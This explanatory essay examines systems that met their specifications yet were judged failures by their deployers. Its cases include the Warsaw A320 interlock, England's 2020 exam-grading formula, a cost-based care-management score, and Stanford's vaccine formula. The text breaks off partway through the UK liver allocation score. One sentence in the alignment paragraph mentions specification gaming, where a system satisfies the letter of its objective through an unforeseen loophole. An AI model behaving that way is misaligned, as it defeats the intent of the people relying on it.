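# Cases where AI met its specification but its deployers judged it a failure

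## What it means to meet a specification and miss its purpose

A *specification* is a stated, checkable description of what a system must output or do. Software written to specifications now helps welfare offices choose which claims to investigate and helps hospitals pick patients for extra care. It also directs police patrols and sorts job applicants. In some cases the software met its specification, but the organisation running it still stopped using it, replaced it or overruled its results. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts a system to use and can stop it. A *withdrawal* is the deployer's decision to stop using a system, as distinct from repairing it.

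Engineers knew about this kind of failure long before anyone used machine learning to score welfare claims. The most useful vocabulary for it comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system is for. In *The meaning of requirements*, the software engineer Michael Jackson (1997) distinguishes it from ordinary programming errors, such as those in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. In the failures he is concerned with, the hardware works correctly and the software satisfies its specification, but the results are not what anyone intended.

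### Requirements, specifications and what lies between them

A *requirement*, in Jackson's sense, is a condition in the world that the system has to bring about, and it need not mention the computer. In his example of a lift, the customer wants the lift to come when somebody presses the button. The computer can only switch the motor on and off, set its direction and read sensors in the shaft. The specification covers only these events, which happen at the boundary between the computer and the rest of the world.

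The program also relies on facts about the lift. In Jackson's example, the sensor at each floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car coasts for another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on leaves the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough for passengers to step out. If the equipment wears and the car coasts for 14 inches, the program still cuts the motor when specified, but the passengers face a drop of nearly six inches.

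The coasting distance is a *domain assumption*: a belief about the world that must be true if meeting the specification is to satisfy the requirement. Jackson and his collaborator Pamela Zave tied the three ideas together in a formula. With S for the specification, D for the domain assumptions (Jackson writes E, for environment) and R for the requirement, it runs:

S, D ⊢ R

The sign in the middle means "entails". If the machine behaves as S describes, and the world is as D describes, then R follows. R has to follow from S and D alone, so anything else the argument needs belongs in D, where somebody can check it. Zave writes that for requirements, the environment "is the only thing".

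University courses teach the formula as a test. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) calls it the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. The lecture slides *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis* (Atlee, Berry and colleagues, 2020) add that S and D must not contradict each other. This condition is sensible because any requirement would follow from a contradiction. According to the slides, when the entailment fails, engineers can strengthen the specification, strengthen the assumptions and prove them valid, or go back to the customer and weaken the requirement. Strengthening an assumption is tempting because it takes only a line of text, but without the proof it changes nothing outside the document.

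*Intent* is wider than any of this and covers what the deploying institution wanted overall, including aims it never wrote down. Michael Jackson (2006) argues in *What can we expect from program verification?* that a formalised requirement is always incomplete, because people decide what they want partly by approving of some features of the system in front of them and objecting to others. People have been doing this with motor vehicles for more than 120 years. So when a deployer complains that a system missed an unwritten aim, the aim may well have been real. But a deployer can also easily invent an aim afterwards, which is a reason to look for evidence of it from before the complaint.

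### The aircraft on the wet runway

The standard illustration is an aircraft example that Michael Jackson made famous. Reverse thrust redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. In flight it would be dangerous, so designers add an interlock, a mechanism that keeps it off until the aircraft is down. In the version that Atlee and colleagues teach, slightly reworded, the pieces are:

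- R: reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- S: reverse thrust is available if and only if the wheel sensor is sending pulses.
- D1: the wheel sensor sends pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- D2: the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

R follows by substitution. S links reverse thrust to pulses, D1 links pulses to turning wheels, and D2 links turning wheels to movement on the runway. Together they link reverse thrust to movement on the runway, which is R.

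On a wet runway, the aircraft aquaplanes when it lands, moving fast while its wheels do not turn. The sensor correctly sends no pulses, so the software correctly withholds reverse thrust. A technician who tested the sensor, software and engines separately would pass all three. R, the requirement that reverse thrust be available while the aircraft is moving along the runway, is still not met, because D2 is false. D2 is the assumption that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving along the runway, and testing the components could not check it.

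D2 also contains two claims. The first is that turning wheels mean the aircraft is on the runway, which guards against reverse thrust in the air. The second is that an aircraft moving on the runway has turning wheels, which the water made false. A designer worried about accidents in flight could examine the first claim carefully and accept the second with little scrutiny.

The computer scientist Daniel Jackson argues in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) that the mistake was writing the critical property in terms too close to the software. He suggests that if it had mentioned being on the ground instead of receiving wheel pulses, somebody might have looked harder at whether the two were equivalent. He makes the same point about radiotherapy, where the property that matters is that the patient does not receive an excessive dose. Correct beam settings in the code don't guarantee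 this, because there are several steps between the settings and the dose the patient receives.

He also warns, correctly, that his account of the aircraft is simplified. It is based on an accident on 14 September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw and two people died. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), reverse thrust on that aircraft depended on the shock absorbers of both main landing gears having compressed, not on wheel rotation. The ground spoilers, the panels on the wing that destroy lift after landing, would extend either if both shock absorbers had compressed or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots.

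The pilots had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and came in about 20 knots faster than usual, banking slightly to the right against a crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The spoilers and reversers unlocked only when the left gear came down, nine seconds and some 755 metres later. The wheel brakes, which depended on the wheels turning, took about four seconds more. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

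The textbook version therefore names the wrong sensor for the reversers, although the investigators did find aquaplaning during the rollout. The argument has the same structure with the correct sensor. The logic checked whether both shock absorbers had compressed, so the false assumption was that an aircraft on the runway is resting its weight on both legs. This aircraft spent nine seconds on the runway without its weight on both legs. The investigators found the aircraft serviceable, and their account of the logic gives no sign that it departed from its design.

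The investigators, however, attributed the accident mainly to the crew's decisions and actions. The pilots continued the landing with a tailwind well over the 10-knot limit, although they could still have gone around for another attempt. The findings list design features that limited the use of the brakes, along with gaps in the operating manual, as also affecting what the crew did. Van Lamsweerde's belated caution in *From Worlds to Machines*, a review of Michael Jackson's work, is about right: the accident "might have resulted" from a wrong belief about the wheels. The example is good evidence that a specification can hold while its requirement fails, but poor evidence that a specification alone can cause a crash.

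It is also debatable whether the aircraft was "on the runway" while only its right landing gear was touching the ground. Michael Jackson insists that each basic term in a requirement needs a rule for recognising the thing in the world, and he shows how easily ordinary words become ambiguous. An airline can hardly do without the word "flight", yet it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two legs flown by different planes are one flight or two. Words like "need", "risk" and "fraud" are no clearer.

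### Verification and validation

*Verification* checks whether a system meets its specification, and *validation* checks whether a system that meets it serves its purpose in use. Michael Jackson repeats the usual slogan, which contrasts building the program right with building the right program. He credits the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra with treating the specification as a firewall that separates the question of whether a program conforms to it from the question of whether people would like to have a conforming program.

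According to Daniel Jackson, engineers need to run about 5,000 test cases without a fault to claim with 99% confidence that a program fails on no more than one input in a thousand. But more verification doesn't help with the wet runway, because if the testers derive their cases from S, the program will pass every one.

Validation has to examine the assumptions in D instead. Van Lamsweerde describes a systematic way to do this, by supposing each assumption is false and looking for circumstances that would make it so. His example is an automatic handbrake that should release when the driver wants to move off. The controller can't observe what the driver wants, so it releases the brake when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. By asking what else raises engine speed, designers can discover without an accident that the air conditioning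 does. On a hot day, the brake could release with nobody's foot on the pedal.

Van Lamsweerde calls assumptions about people *expectations*. One example is "The driver will press the accelerator when she wants to start." No program can enforce this, so the deployer may need training or written procedures to make it true. Institutions depend on similar expectations, for example that a caseworker will read the file or that a nurse will answer the alert.

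Validation before launch is also limited because a new system changes its surroundings. Michael Jackson points out that D has to describe the world as it will be once the system is running, and he names human habits and skills among the hardest things to predict. An assumption can be true when the deployer checks it and false a year later, partly because of the system itself.

### False positives, base rates and precision

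Many of the systems that institutions use are designed to flag cases, as Amsterdam's welfare model flagged applications for investigation. A *false positive* is a person or event that the system flags wrongly. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that have the feature the system is meant to detect. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that the system flagged correctly.

Suppose a specification says that a screening tool must flag at least 80% of irregular benefit claims and no more than 10% of regular ones. Suppose too that a tool hits both figures exactly, on 10,000 claims. How useful it is still depends on how many of the claims are irregular to begin with:

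| Base rate | Irregular claims | Flagged rightly | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 800 | 67% |
| 5% | 500 | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 990 | 7% |

The tool meets its specification in every row, but in the bottom row investigators open 1,070 files to find 80 irregular claims, and 990 people are wrongly suspected. A requirement that most investigations find an irregularity would be met at a base rate of 20% but not at 5%. The base rate is a domain assumption that is easy to get wrong. A supplier who tested the tool on a sample in which a fifth of the claims were irregular could truthfully report a precision of 67% to an office where it would be 7%.

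### Where the gap can open

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, a *misspecification* is a specification that a system can meet without fulfilling the intent behind it. Much of the field's attention has gone to specification gaming, where a system finds an unforeseen way to satisfy the letter of its objective. But a fixed rule like the A320's can also be misspecified, even if the system following it never searches for loopholes.

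In an institution, many steps can separate a system's output from its purpose, and several of them can cause it to miss that purpose. One is the choice of target. A deployer that can't measure what it wants will often settle for a *proxy target*, a measurable quantity that the system predicts or optimises instead. Michael Jackson gives a pre-AI example from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, where a control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open. The indicator tracked the current in the electromagnet that operated the valve rather than the valve's position, and the valve had failed to close.

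A system can also meet its specification and miss its purpose when the base rate, the records or people's habits in actual use differ from what its designers assumed. The problem may instead be the action that follows, since an accurate alert achieves little if nobody is free to respond to it or if the response does not help. A deployer may also have faithfully automated a rule that it had no legal power to apply.

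The last is the discretion left to staff. *Override* is a human official's power to replace the system's result with another. The Warsaw pilots had no override for the spoilers and reversers, and the investigators recommended that Airbus look into an emergency way to bypass the interlock. Caseworkers and clinicians may have no override either. They may also have the formal power but no time to use it, or use it so often that the system's output hardly matters. Daniel Jackson advises treating operators as a component of the system whenever its dependability rests on what they do, and designing their procedures along with the software.

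## Which cases count, and how many are documented

A case must pass two tests to count. The *specification test* requires evidence that the system met a stated specification. The *deployer test* requires that the deployer itself judged the result a failure, by withdrawing the system, replacing it or overruling its results. Automated systems that public bodies have cancelled are easy to find, but many are poor examples of the failure Michael Jackson described, because they never worked properly or because a court stopped them while their operators still stood by them.

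The best evidence for the specification test is a document written before the system ran, together with a measurement made afterwards. For the deployer test, a stated reason for withdrawing a system is better evidence than the withdrawal alone, since organisations also drop systems to save money or end bad publicity.

### England's 2020 exam grades

One of the best-documented cases is outside welfare, healthcare, policing and hiring. In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, used a fairly simple statistical formula to award grades instead.

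The specification began on 31 March, when the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". Ofqual then set itself five aims, listed in its technical report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*. The most important was to give students the grades they would most likely have achieved in their exams. The others were to use a common method for as many students as possible, protect students from systematic advantage or disadvantage, use a process that exam boards could deliver on time, and choose a method that was easy to explain. In a public consultation, 89% of respondents agreed with these aims.

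Teachers sent in two things for every student in every subject: the grade they thought the student would have got, and the student's rank among classmates. Ofqual trusted the ranks more than the grades. Earlier research suggested that teachers' estimates were right about half the time, too high about a third of the time and too low about a sixth of the time. But their estimates correlated fairly well with actual grades (between 0.76 and 0.85), so teachers seemed to know who was stronger than whom. The formula therefore worked as follows:

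1. For each school and subject, take the spread of grades that the school's students achieved in recent years.
2. Shift it up or down if this year's students had stronger or weaker earlier results than their predecessors.
3. Hand out the resulting grades in rank order, best student first.

For larger groups, Ofqual did not use the teachers' grades at all. If nobody at a school had got an A* in chemistry in the past three years, and this year's group looked no stronger on its earlier results, the school's best chemistry student would get an A at most, however good she was. Where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting both past and current entries, the statistics were too unreliable, so Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' grades and used them unchanged in the smallest groups.

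The national results show what the formula did. The figures are the percentages of A-level grades in England at or above each level:

| Grade | 2019 exams | Teachers' grades, 2020 | Formula, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.7 | 13.9 | 8.9 |
| A | 25.2 | 37.7 | 27.6 |
| B | 51.1 | 64.9 | 53.8 |
| C | 75.5 | 87.0 | 78.0 |

The formula kept the grade profile close to that of 2019, as the minister had asked. The share of grades at A and above rose by 2.4 percentage points, more than the usual yearly change, and Ofqual attributed the rise to the small groups and to its policy of giving students the benefit of the doubt. To keep the profile close to 2019's, the formula lowered 39.1% of the teachers' A-level grades (about 281,000) and raised only 2.2%.

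The record on Ofqual's own aims is more mixed. Independent schools, which have many small classes, went from 43.9% of grades at A or above in 2019 to 48.6%, while sixth-form and further education colleges went from 20.5% to 20.8%. Ofqual argued that independent schools would have had a bigger advantage under unadjusted teachers' grades. That may be true, but it doesn't address how little colleges gained compared with 2019. However, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, a review of the models used across the UK, reports that the regulators' analyses showed that attainment gaps between groups of students did not widen.

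Nobody could check whether the formula met its main aim, because nobody sat the exams. Ofqual tested it on 2019 data. Among schools with at least ten entries in a subject, the formula put more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test relied on teachers' rankings being correct, which was one of the domain assumptions that most needed checking. An error of one grade also matters a great deal to a student whose university place depends on it.

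The specification also contained a conflict that no improvement in the formula would remove. Ofqual could not both give each student the most likely grade and keep the usual distribution of grades. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, gave MPs an example in the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020). Take 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. All of them can reasonably call themselves A-grade students, but in a normal year about 200 would have a bad day and get a B. If Ofqual gave each student the most likely grade, it would award 1,000 As. To keep the usual distribution, it could award only about 800, and would have to use rankings and statistics to choose which 200 students got a B.

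The withdrawal took four days. Students received their A-level results on Thursday 13 August. On Saturday afternoon Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, and that evening Williamson asked the board to reconsider them. Taylor told MPs that the board met at around ten that night and that Ofqual decided on Sunday evening to fall back on teachers' grades. On Monday 17 August, Taylor announced that each student would get the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one (*Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, 2020). Schools had the revised A-level grades by 19 August, according to the government's guidance page, *Coronavirus COVID-19 cancellation of GCSEs, AS and A levels in 2020* (2020). GCSE results, mostly for 16-year-olds, came out the next day under the same rule.

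As for the deployer test, Ofqual (2020) told the committee in writing that the approach had failed to win public confidence even when it was "operating exactly as we had intended it to". Deployers rarely state so plainly that a system both worked as intended and failed. Ofqual had an interest in saying so, since the statement moves the blame from its formula to the policy of awarding calculated grades at all. Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades* quotes Williamson as giving a different reason, that the process had produced more serious inconsistencies than appeals could resolve.

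Ofqual had foreseen some of these. It estimated that the formula would misjudge about 0.2% of grades, those of strong students at schools with weak past results. It could not tell in advance which grades needed changing, so it left them to appeals. Robert Halfon, the committee's chair, complained that Ofqual had recognised the problem and "chose to carry on", according to The Independent's *Ofqual ‘chose to carry on’ despite concerns over exam results algorithm*. The criticism is fair, but an error of that size cannot explain why Ofqual abandoned the whole set of grades. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used different models, and the Office for Statistics Regulation found that all four failed to win public confidence, so a fault specific to Ofqual's formula is a less likely explanation.

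Taylor told MPs that the law already required Ofqual to award grades that were valid, kept to the standard of earlier years and commanded public confidence, so there is evidence that public confidence was a requirement before the complaints began. The minister's direction was for a distribution, however, and Ofqual's five aims included confidence only as a reason for using a method that was easy to explain, an aim it ranked below the others. The regulators tested public acceptability, but according to the Office for Statistics Regulation they mainly asked people about the process for calculating grades, and much less about its effect on individual students.

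The exam formula therefore meets both criteria if "specification" means the distribution the minister asked for. Nobody can show that it gave individual students the right grades.

### Three catalogues of abandoned systems

It is much harder to say how common such cases are. Three groups of researchers have catalogued abandoned systems, but none set out to check whether the systems had met their specifications.

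Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, looked for automated systems that governments had paused or cancelled in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand, the UK and the US. They asked experts for examples and searched news reports, government documents and organisations' websites, and found 61 cases. They also studied 12 more closely and interviewed 23 people. Only 31 of the 61 ended after going into use. Another 9 ended after a pilot and 3 during development. The remaining 18 were bans or moratoriums that the researchers classed as pre-emptive, many of them on facial recognition.

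Redden and colleagues recorded the reasons too, allowing several for each system. Officials' or politicians' doubts about effectiveness played a part in 31 cases, criticism or protest from civil society in 26, critical media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19. (It is a coincidence that the number 31 turns up twice.)

Redden and colleagues explain effectiveness as whether the system is doing what it was designed to do, so the effectiveness figure may well count systems that officials doubted were meeting their specification. But officials probably did not draw the line so neatly, and some of the 31 systems may have done exactly what their designers asked and still achieved nothing useful. The figure does not separate these from systems that fell short of their specification.

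Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns to get rid of algorithms that critics considered harmful. They drew on research articles, incident databases, experts and web searches, then chose cases that covered many fields and had enough public documentation. They stopped adding cases when new ones no longer produced new themes. Of the 40 systems, 24 had been abandoned by the time they wrote. The sample was not meant to be representative, so this 60% is not an estimate of how often such campaigns succeed. They also counted a product as abandoned if at least one user had dropped it. PredPol, which forecasts where crime will occur, counted as abandoned even though only some of the dozens of American police departments that had used it had stopped.

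Their study does include material close to the cases at issue. Critics often objected to more than whether an algorithm worked, and Johnson and colleagues point out that a more accurate surveillance tool could do just as much damage to civil rights. But critics' objections don't show that the deployer judged the system a failure. The study also relies on public sources, and relatively few owners had publicly explained why they abandoned a system.

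*To Build or Not to Build* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) starts from the largest pool of cases. It uses the AIAAIC repository, a crowdsourced database of AI incidents and controversies, which held 2,109 entries in October 2025. Chappidi and Singh searched the field that describes how the developer or deployer responded, using words such as "suspension", "scrapped" and "withdrawal", and found 143 entries. After reading these, they removed 52 that did not involve AI or where the system had survived in some form. That left 91 abandonments, 77 of them after deployment. The search would have missed any withdrawal that a contributor had described in other words or left out.

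Chappidi and Singh also put both inappropriate success criteria and insufficient performance under "development lifecycle challenges", so a system that met a bad specification would be counted with one that missed a good one. This is reasonable for their purpose, which was to show how many different pressures lead organisations to abandon AI, but it means that nobody can work out the number of misspecified systems from their totals.

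The catalogues do give rough upper limits. A system that never ran cannot have met its specification in use, so at most 40 of the 61 systems that Redden and colleagues found could pass both tests. The limit is 24 for Johnson and colleagues and, leaving pilots aside, 77 for Chappidi and Singh. The true numbers are probably much lower. Adding the limits would also count some systems twice, because the Dutch SyRI system is in the first two catalogues and Johnson and colleagues used the AIAAIC repository as one of their sources.

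Some cases must also be missing from every catalogue. Chappidi and Singh surveyed 28 practitioners and heard about 12 abandoned projects, many of which had ended before deployment for reasons such as a lack of money or usable data. Projects like these rarely reach the news. A proper count would need each system's written specification, a measurement against it and the deployer's reason for stopping. All three are available for the exam case, largely because a parliamentary committee and a statistics regulator looked for them.

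### Well-known systems that fail a test

Several of the best-known failures of automated decision-making do not qualify, or qualify only in part:

| System | Did it meet a stated specification? | Did the deployer judge it a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model | It fell short of the vendor's figures | The vendor repaired it |
| MiDAS, Michigan | No good evidence that it did | Yes, for automated fraud findings |
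| SyRI, Netherlands | Unknown | No, a court stopped it |
| COMPAS, United States | Disputed | Not in the best-known case |
| UK welfare prototypes | Never tested in wide use | Dropped, but not clearly as failures |

Epic, an American supplier of hospital records software, offered a model that warned staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported in 2021 that the model scored 0.63 on a common measure of how well a model separates patients with a condition from those without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had given its customers figures of 0.76 to 0.83. Johnson and colleagues describe how Epic then overhauled the model, changing its inputs and the target it predicted, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. The change of target suggests that the specification was part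 of the problem. But the model had also missed its advertised accuracy, and Epic repaired it rather than withdrawing it.

MiDAS is harder to classify. Michigan's unemployment agency introduced it in 2013 and, according to Redden and colleagues, stopped using it for automated fraud assessments in 2015. The agency reviewed some 22,000 of the automated findings and concluded that about 93% involved no fraud. If the specification asked the software only to flag mismatches between records, MiDAS may have met it, and the case would then resemble Australia's Robodebt scheme, where the rule itself was at fault. Without the specification to check, a 93% error rate looks more like an ordinary malfunction.

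SyRI combined data from several Dutch government bodies to pick out people for fraud investigations. The Dutch state defended it in court, but SyRI ended in 2020 because judges found that the law behind it violated the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had kept the risk model secret, so outsiders could not check whether it met any specification. Johnson and colleagues write that the algorithm in this case falsely predicted benefits fraud by thousands of low-income residents. They seem to have merged SyRI with the separate Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families. Merging the two makes SyRI look like a system with a known and very poor record.

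COMPAS is a commercial score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. The vendor replied that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending in both groups. ProPublica and the vendor were measuring different kinds of fairness, so whether COMPAS met its specification depends on which kind the specification required. In the same year, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges keep using the score, with written warnings about its limits, so that court did not treat COMPAS as a failure.

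The Guardian reported in January 2025 that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most of the benefits system, had dropped at least six AI prototypes, including one to help jobcentre staff and one to speed up disability payments. The department dropped them before they had gone into wide use. A prototype can meet every target in its trial and still be dropped for a cheaper idea, so dropping one is weak evidence that its specification was wrong.

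## Healthcare: ranking patients by a measure that stood in for need

Hospitals often have more patients who could benefit from a service than places, so they rank the patients. They usually want to rank by need, but medical records have no entry for need. Developers therefore use a proxy target that the records do contain, such as a patient's bills.

### What a proxy target leaves out

Call the quantity the institution cares about Y\* and the proxy target Y. If Ŷ is the system's prediction and all three are on the same scale, the error that matters has two parts:

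Ŷ − Y\* = (Ŷ − Y) + (Y − Y\*)

Developers measure Ŷ − Y whenever they test a model against records. This test can't measure Y − Y\*, because the records contain Y but not Y\*. A model can therefore predict Y perfectly and still rank people badly. In Michael Jackson's terms, the specification is to predict Y, the requirement is to rank people by Y\*, and the domain assumption is that Y follows Y\* closely enough.

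A gap between Y and Y\* does no harm to a ranking if it is the same for everybody. The trouble starts when it is bigger for some people than for others. Suppose two patients have the same four chronic conditions, equally severe. Patient A lives near a clinic and has paid sick leave. Patient B works hourly shifts and lives two bus rides away, so she puts off appointments until something goes wrong. Their bills for the year might look like this:

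| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic visits | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Specialist care | $4,000 | $0 |
| Medicines | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Emergency care | $0 | $3,000 |
| Total | $12,000 | $6,500 |

Suppose the hospital offers extra help to anyone with a predicted cost above $10,000, and its model predicts both totals to the dollar. A gets the help and B doesn't. If each further condition added $2,000 to B's bills, she would need two more to qualify. A more accurate model wouldn't help her, because this one already has no prediction error.

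### The care-management score

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated health problems dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help with coordinating treatment. Because these programmes are expensive, health systems use commercial software to choose who gets a place. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. Unlike most outside researchers, they could see the product's inputs, its scores and the exact quantity it predicted.

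The software used each patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, to predict their total medical costs for the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The data covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, between 2013 and 2015. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the later costs and health of Black and white patients with the same score. Costs were similar, averaging $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients at the median score, and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5% of scores. But Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse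 blood pressure, diabetes, cholesterol, anaemia and kidney function than white patients with the same score.

Both results can be true because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and surgery and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, much like patient B. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of insurance can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination in medicine. They write that in these circumstances "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

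To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated swapping healthier white patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They measured illness by counting chronic conditions, but this count is also a proxy because the records include only diagnosed conditions. People who see doctors less often probably have more undiagnosed illness, so the real gap may be wider.

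The researchers also tested what would happen with a different target. They trained three new models in the same way on the same hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
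| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the group nearly doubles between the first row and the last, though all three are defensible ways to choose patients for the programme. A developer who compared them only on overall accuracy would have little reason to worry about which one they used.

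Cost was an understandable target because the programme existed partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used products, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. But total cost is a doubtful choice even for saving money. Care management mostly works by preventing emergencies, and it increases spending on primary care, so avoidable cost would suit that purpose better. Health systems also assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from the programme, and that assumption could be wrong whatever the target.

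Doctors had the final say over most enrolments, but they corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have produced 29.2%.

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients in its own data. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They agreed to keep working on better targets for a later version of the product.

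The score met its specification if that was to predict cost, a target it hit, unlike the Epic sepsis model. If the specification was the product's stated goal of predicting complex health needs, the score did not meet it for Black patients. The evidence that the deployer judged the score a failure is weak. The manufacturer accepted the criticism and began a repair, but the manufacturer is not the deployer, and Obermeyer and colleagues do not report that the hospital stopped using the score.

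### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine, the university's hospital system, had 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine for its first round and far more staff than that, so it used a formula to decide who went first. STAT News' *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (2020) describes the formula as a set of rules that combined facts about the employee, such as age, with facts about the job and public health guidance. It was not trained on data. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*, a hospital slide showed that the formula scored each employee from 0 to 3.48, using age, the prevalence of COVID-19 and the state health department's guidelines.

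The resulting list included only seven residents and fellows, The Verge reported in *Stanford algorithm decided to vaccinate only seven of its frontline COVID-19 workers* (2020). Residents are doctors who are still training. In a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2020), Stanford's chief residents wrote that the hospital had selected senior faculty who had worked from home since March and had no in-person patients, while residents were in their tenth month of wearing N95 masks.

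A chief resident's email to colleagues gave two reasons for residents' low scores, according to Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020). The formula gave points for an employee's "location", such as a particular nursing unit, and residents got none because they had no assigned location. They also got fewer points for age because they were young.

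Age and unit are each reasonable inputs, because older people are more likely to become seriously ill with COVID-19 and a nurse's unit is a good indicator of how often she meets infected patients. But residents move between units, and the formula treated an unknown location like a safe one. Residents therefore got no points for exposure and had little to offset their low scores for age. The hospital wanted to protect people at high risk, but the formula left out much of what put residents at risk.

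Other hospitals used a more direct measure of infection risk. Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* reports that UCSF Medical Center in San Francisco gave priority to employees who had the most contact with patients, including janitors, and that Kaiser Permanente did much the same at 21 medical centres. Contact with patients is also a proxy, but it doesn't depend on having a fixed workplace.

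Anyone who knew the hospital could have seen that seven was far too few. Residents told Palo Alto Online that they had contacted the vaccine task force and that it had not changed the list. After staff protested on 18 December, the hospital apologised, dropped the formula and gave more doses to front-line residents and fellows. The Stanford Daily reported that it was on track to offer vaccine to all front-line workers by the end of the month. New deliveries made this much easier, since Stanford expected nearly 25,000 doses by the end of the year.

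The case clearly passes the deployer test. It probably passes the specification test too, since the hospital had written the formula down and the residents' low scores follow from its inputs. But a Stanford spokesperson told The Verge that the hospital took responsibility for "errors in the execution" of its plan. If the designers had meant residents to receive location points and somebody failed to enter the data, the fault was an ordinary mistake. Nobody outside the hospital seems to have recalculated the scores to check.

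### The UK liver score

Britain's system for allocating donated livers is a harder case, because its operator still uses it and it may have saved lives. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme in March 2018. Before that, livers went to transplant centres by region and each centre chose among its patients by need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. The change aimed to gain more years of life from each donated liver and reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

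The scheme could have favoured the sickest patients, those likely to live longest after a transplant, or those who would gain the most life from one, according to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity. The NHS chose the third option. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, in simulations, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life overall.

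The Transplant Benefit Score puts this into practice for most adults on the list. It uses seven facts about the donor and 21 about the patient to predict how long the patient would survive with this liver and without a transplant, then subtracts the second figure from the first. The patient with the largest difference is offered the liver first. But the score counts only the first five years of survival. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, quote the reason, which was that data were readily available for five years but not for longer.

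Some invented figures show what the limit does:

| Predicted years of life | Patient aged 62 | Patient aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Without a transplant | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| With a transplant, first five years only | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Benefit that the score counts | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| With a transplant, whole life | 14 | 35 |
| Benefit over a whole life | 13.2 | 32.6 |

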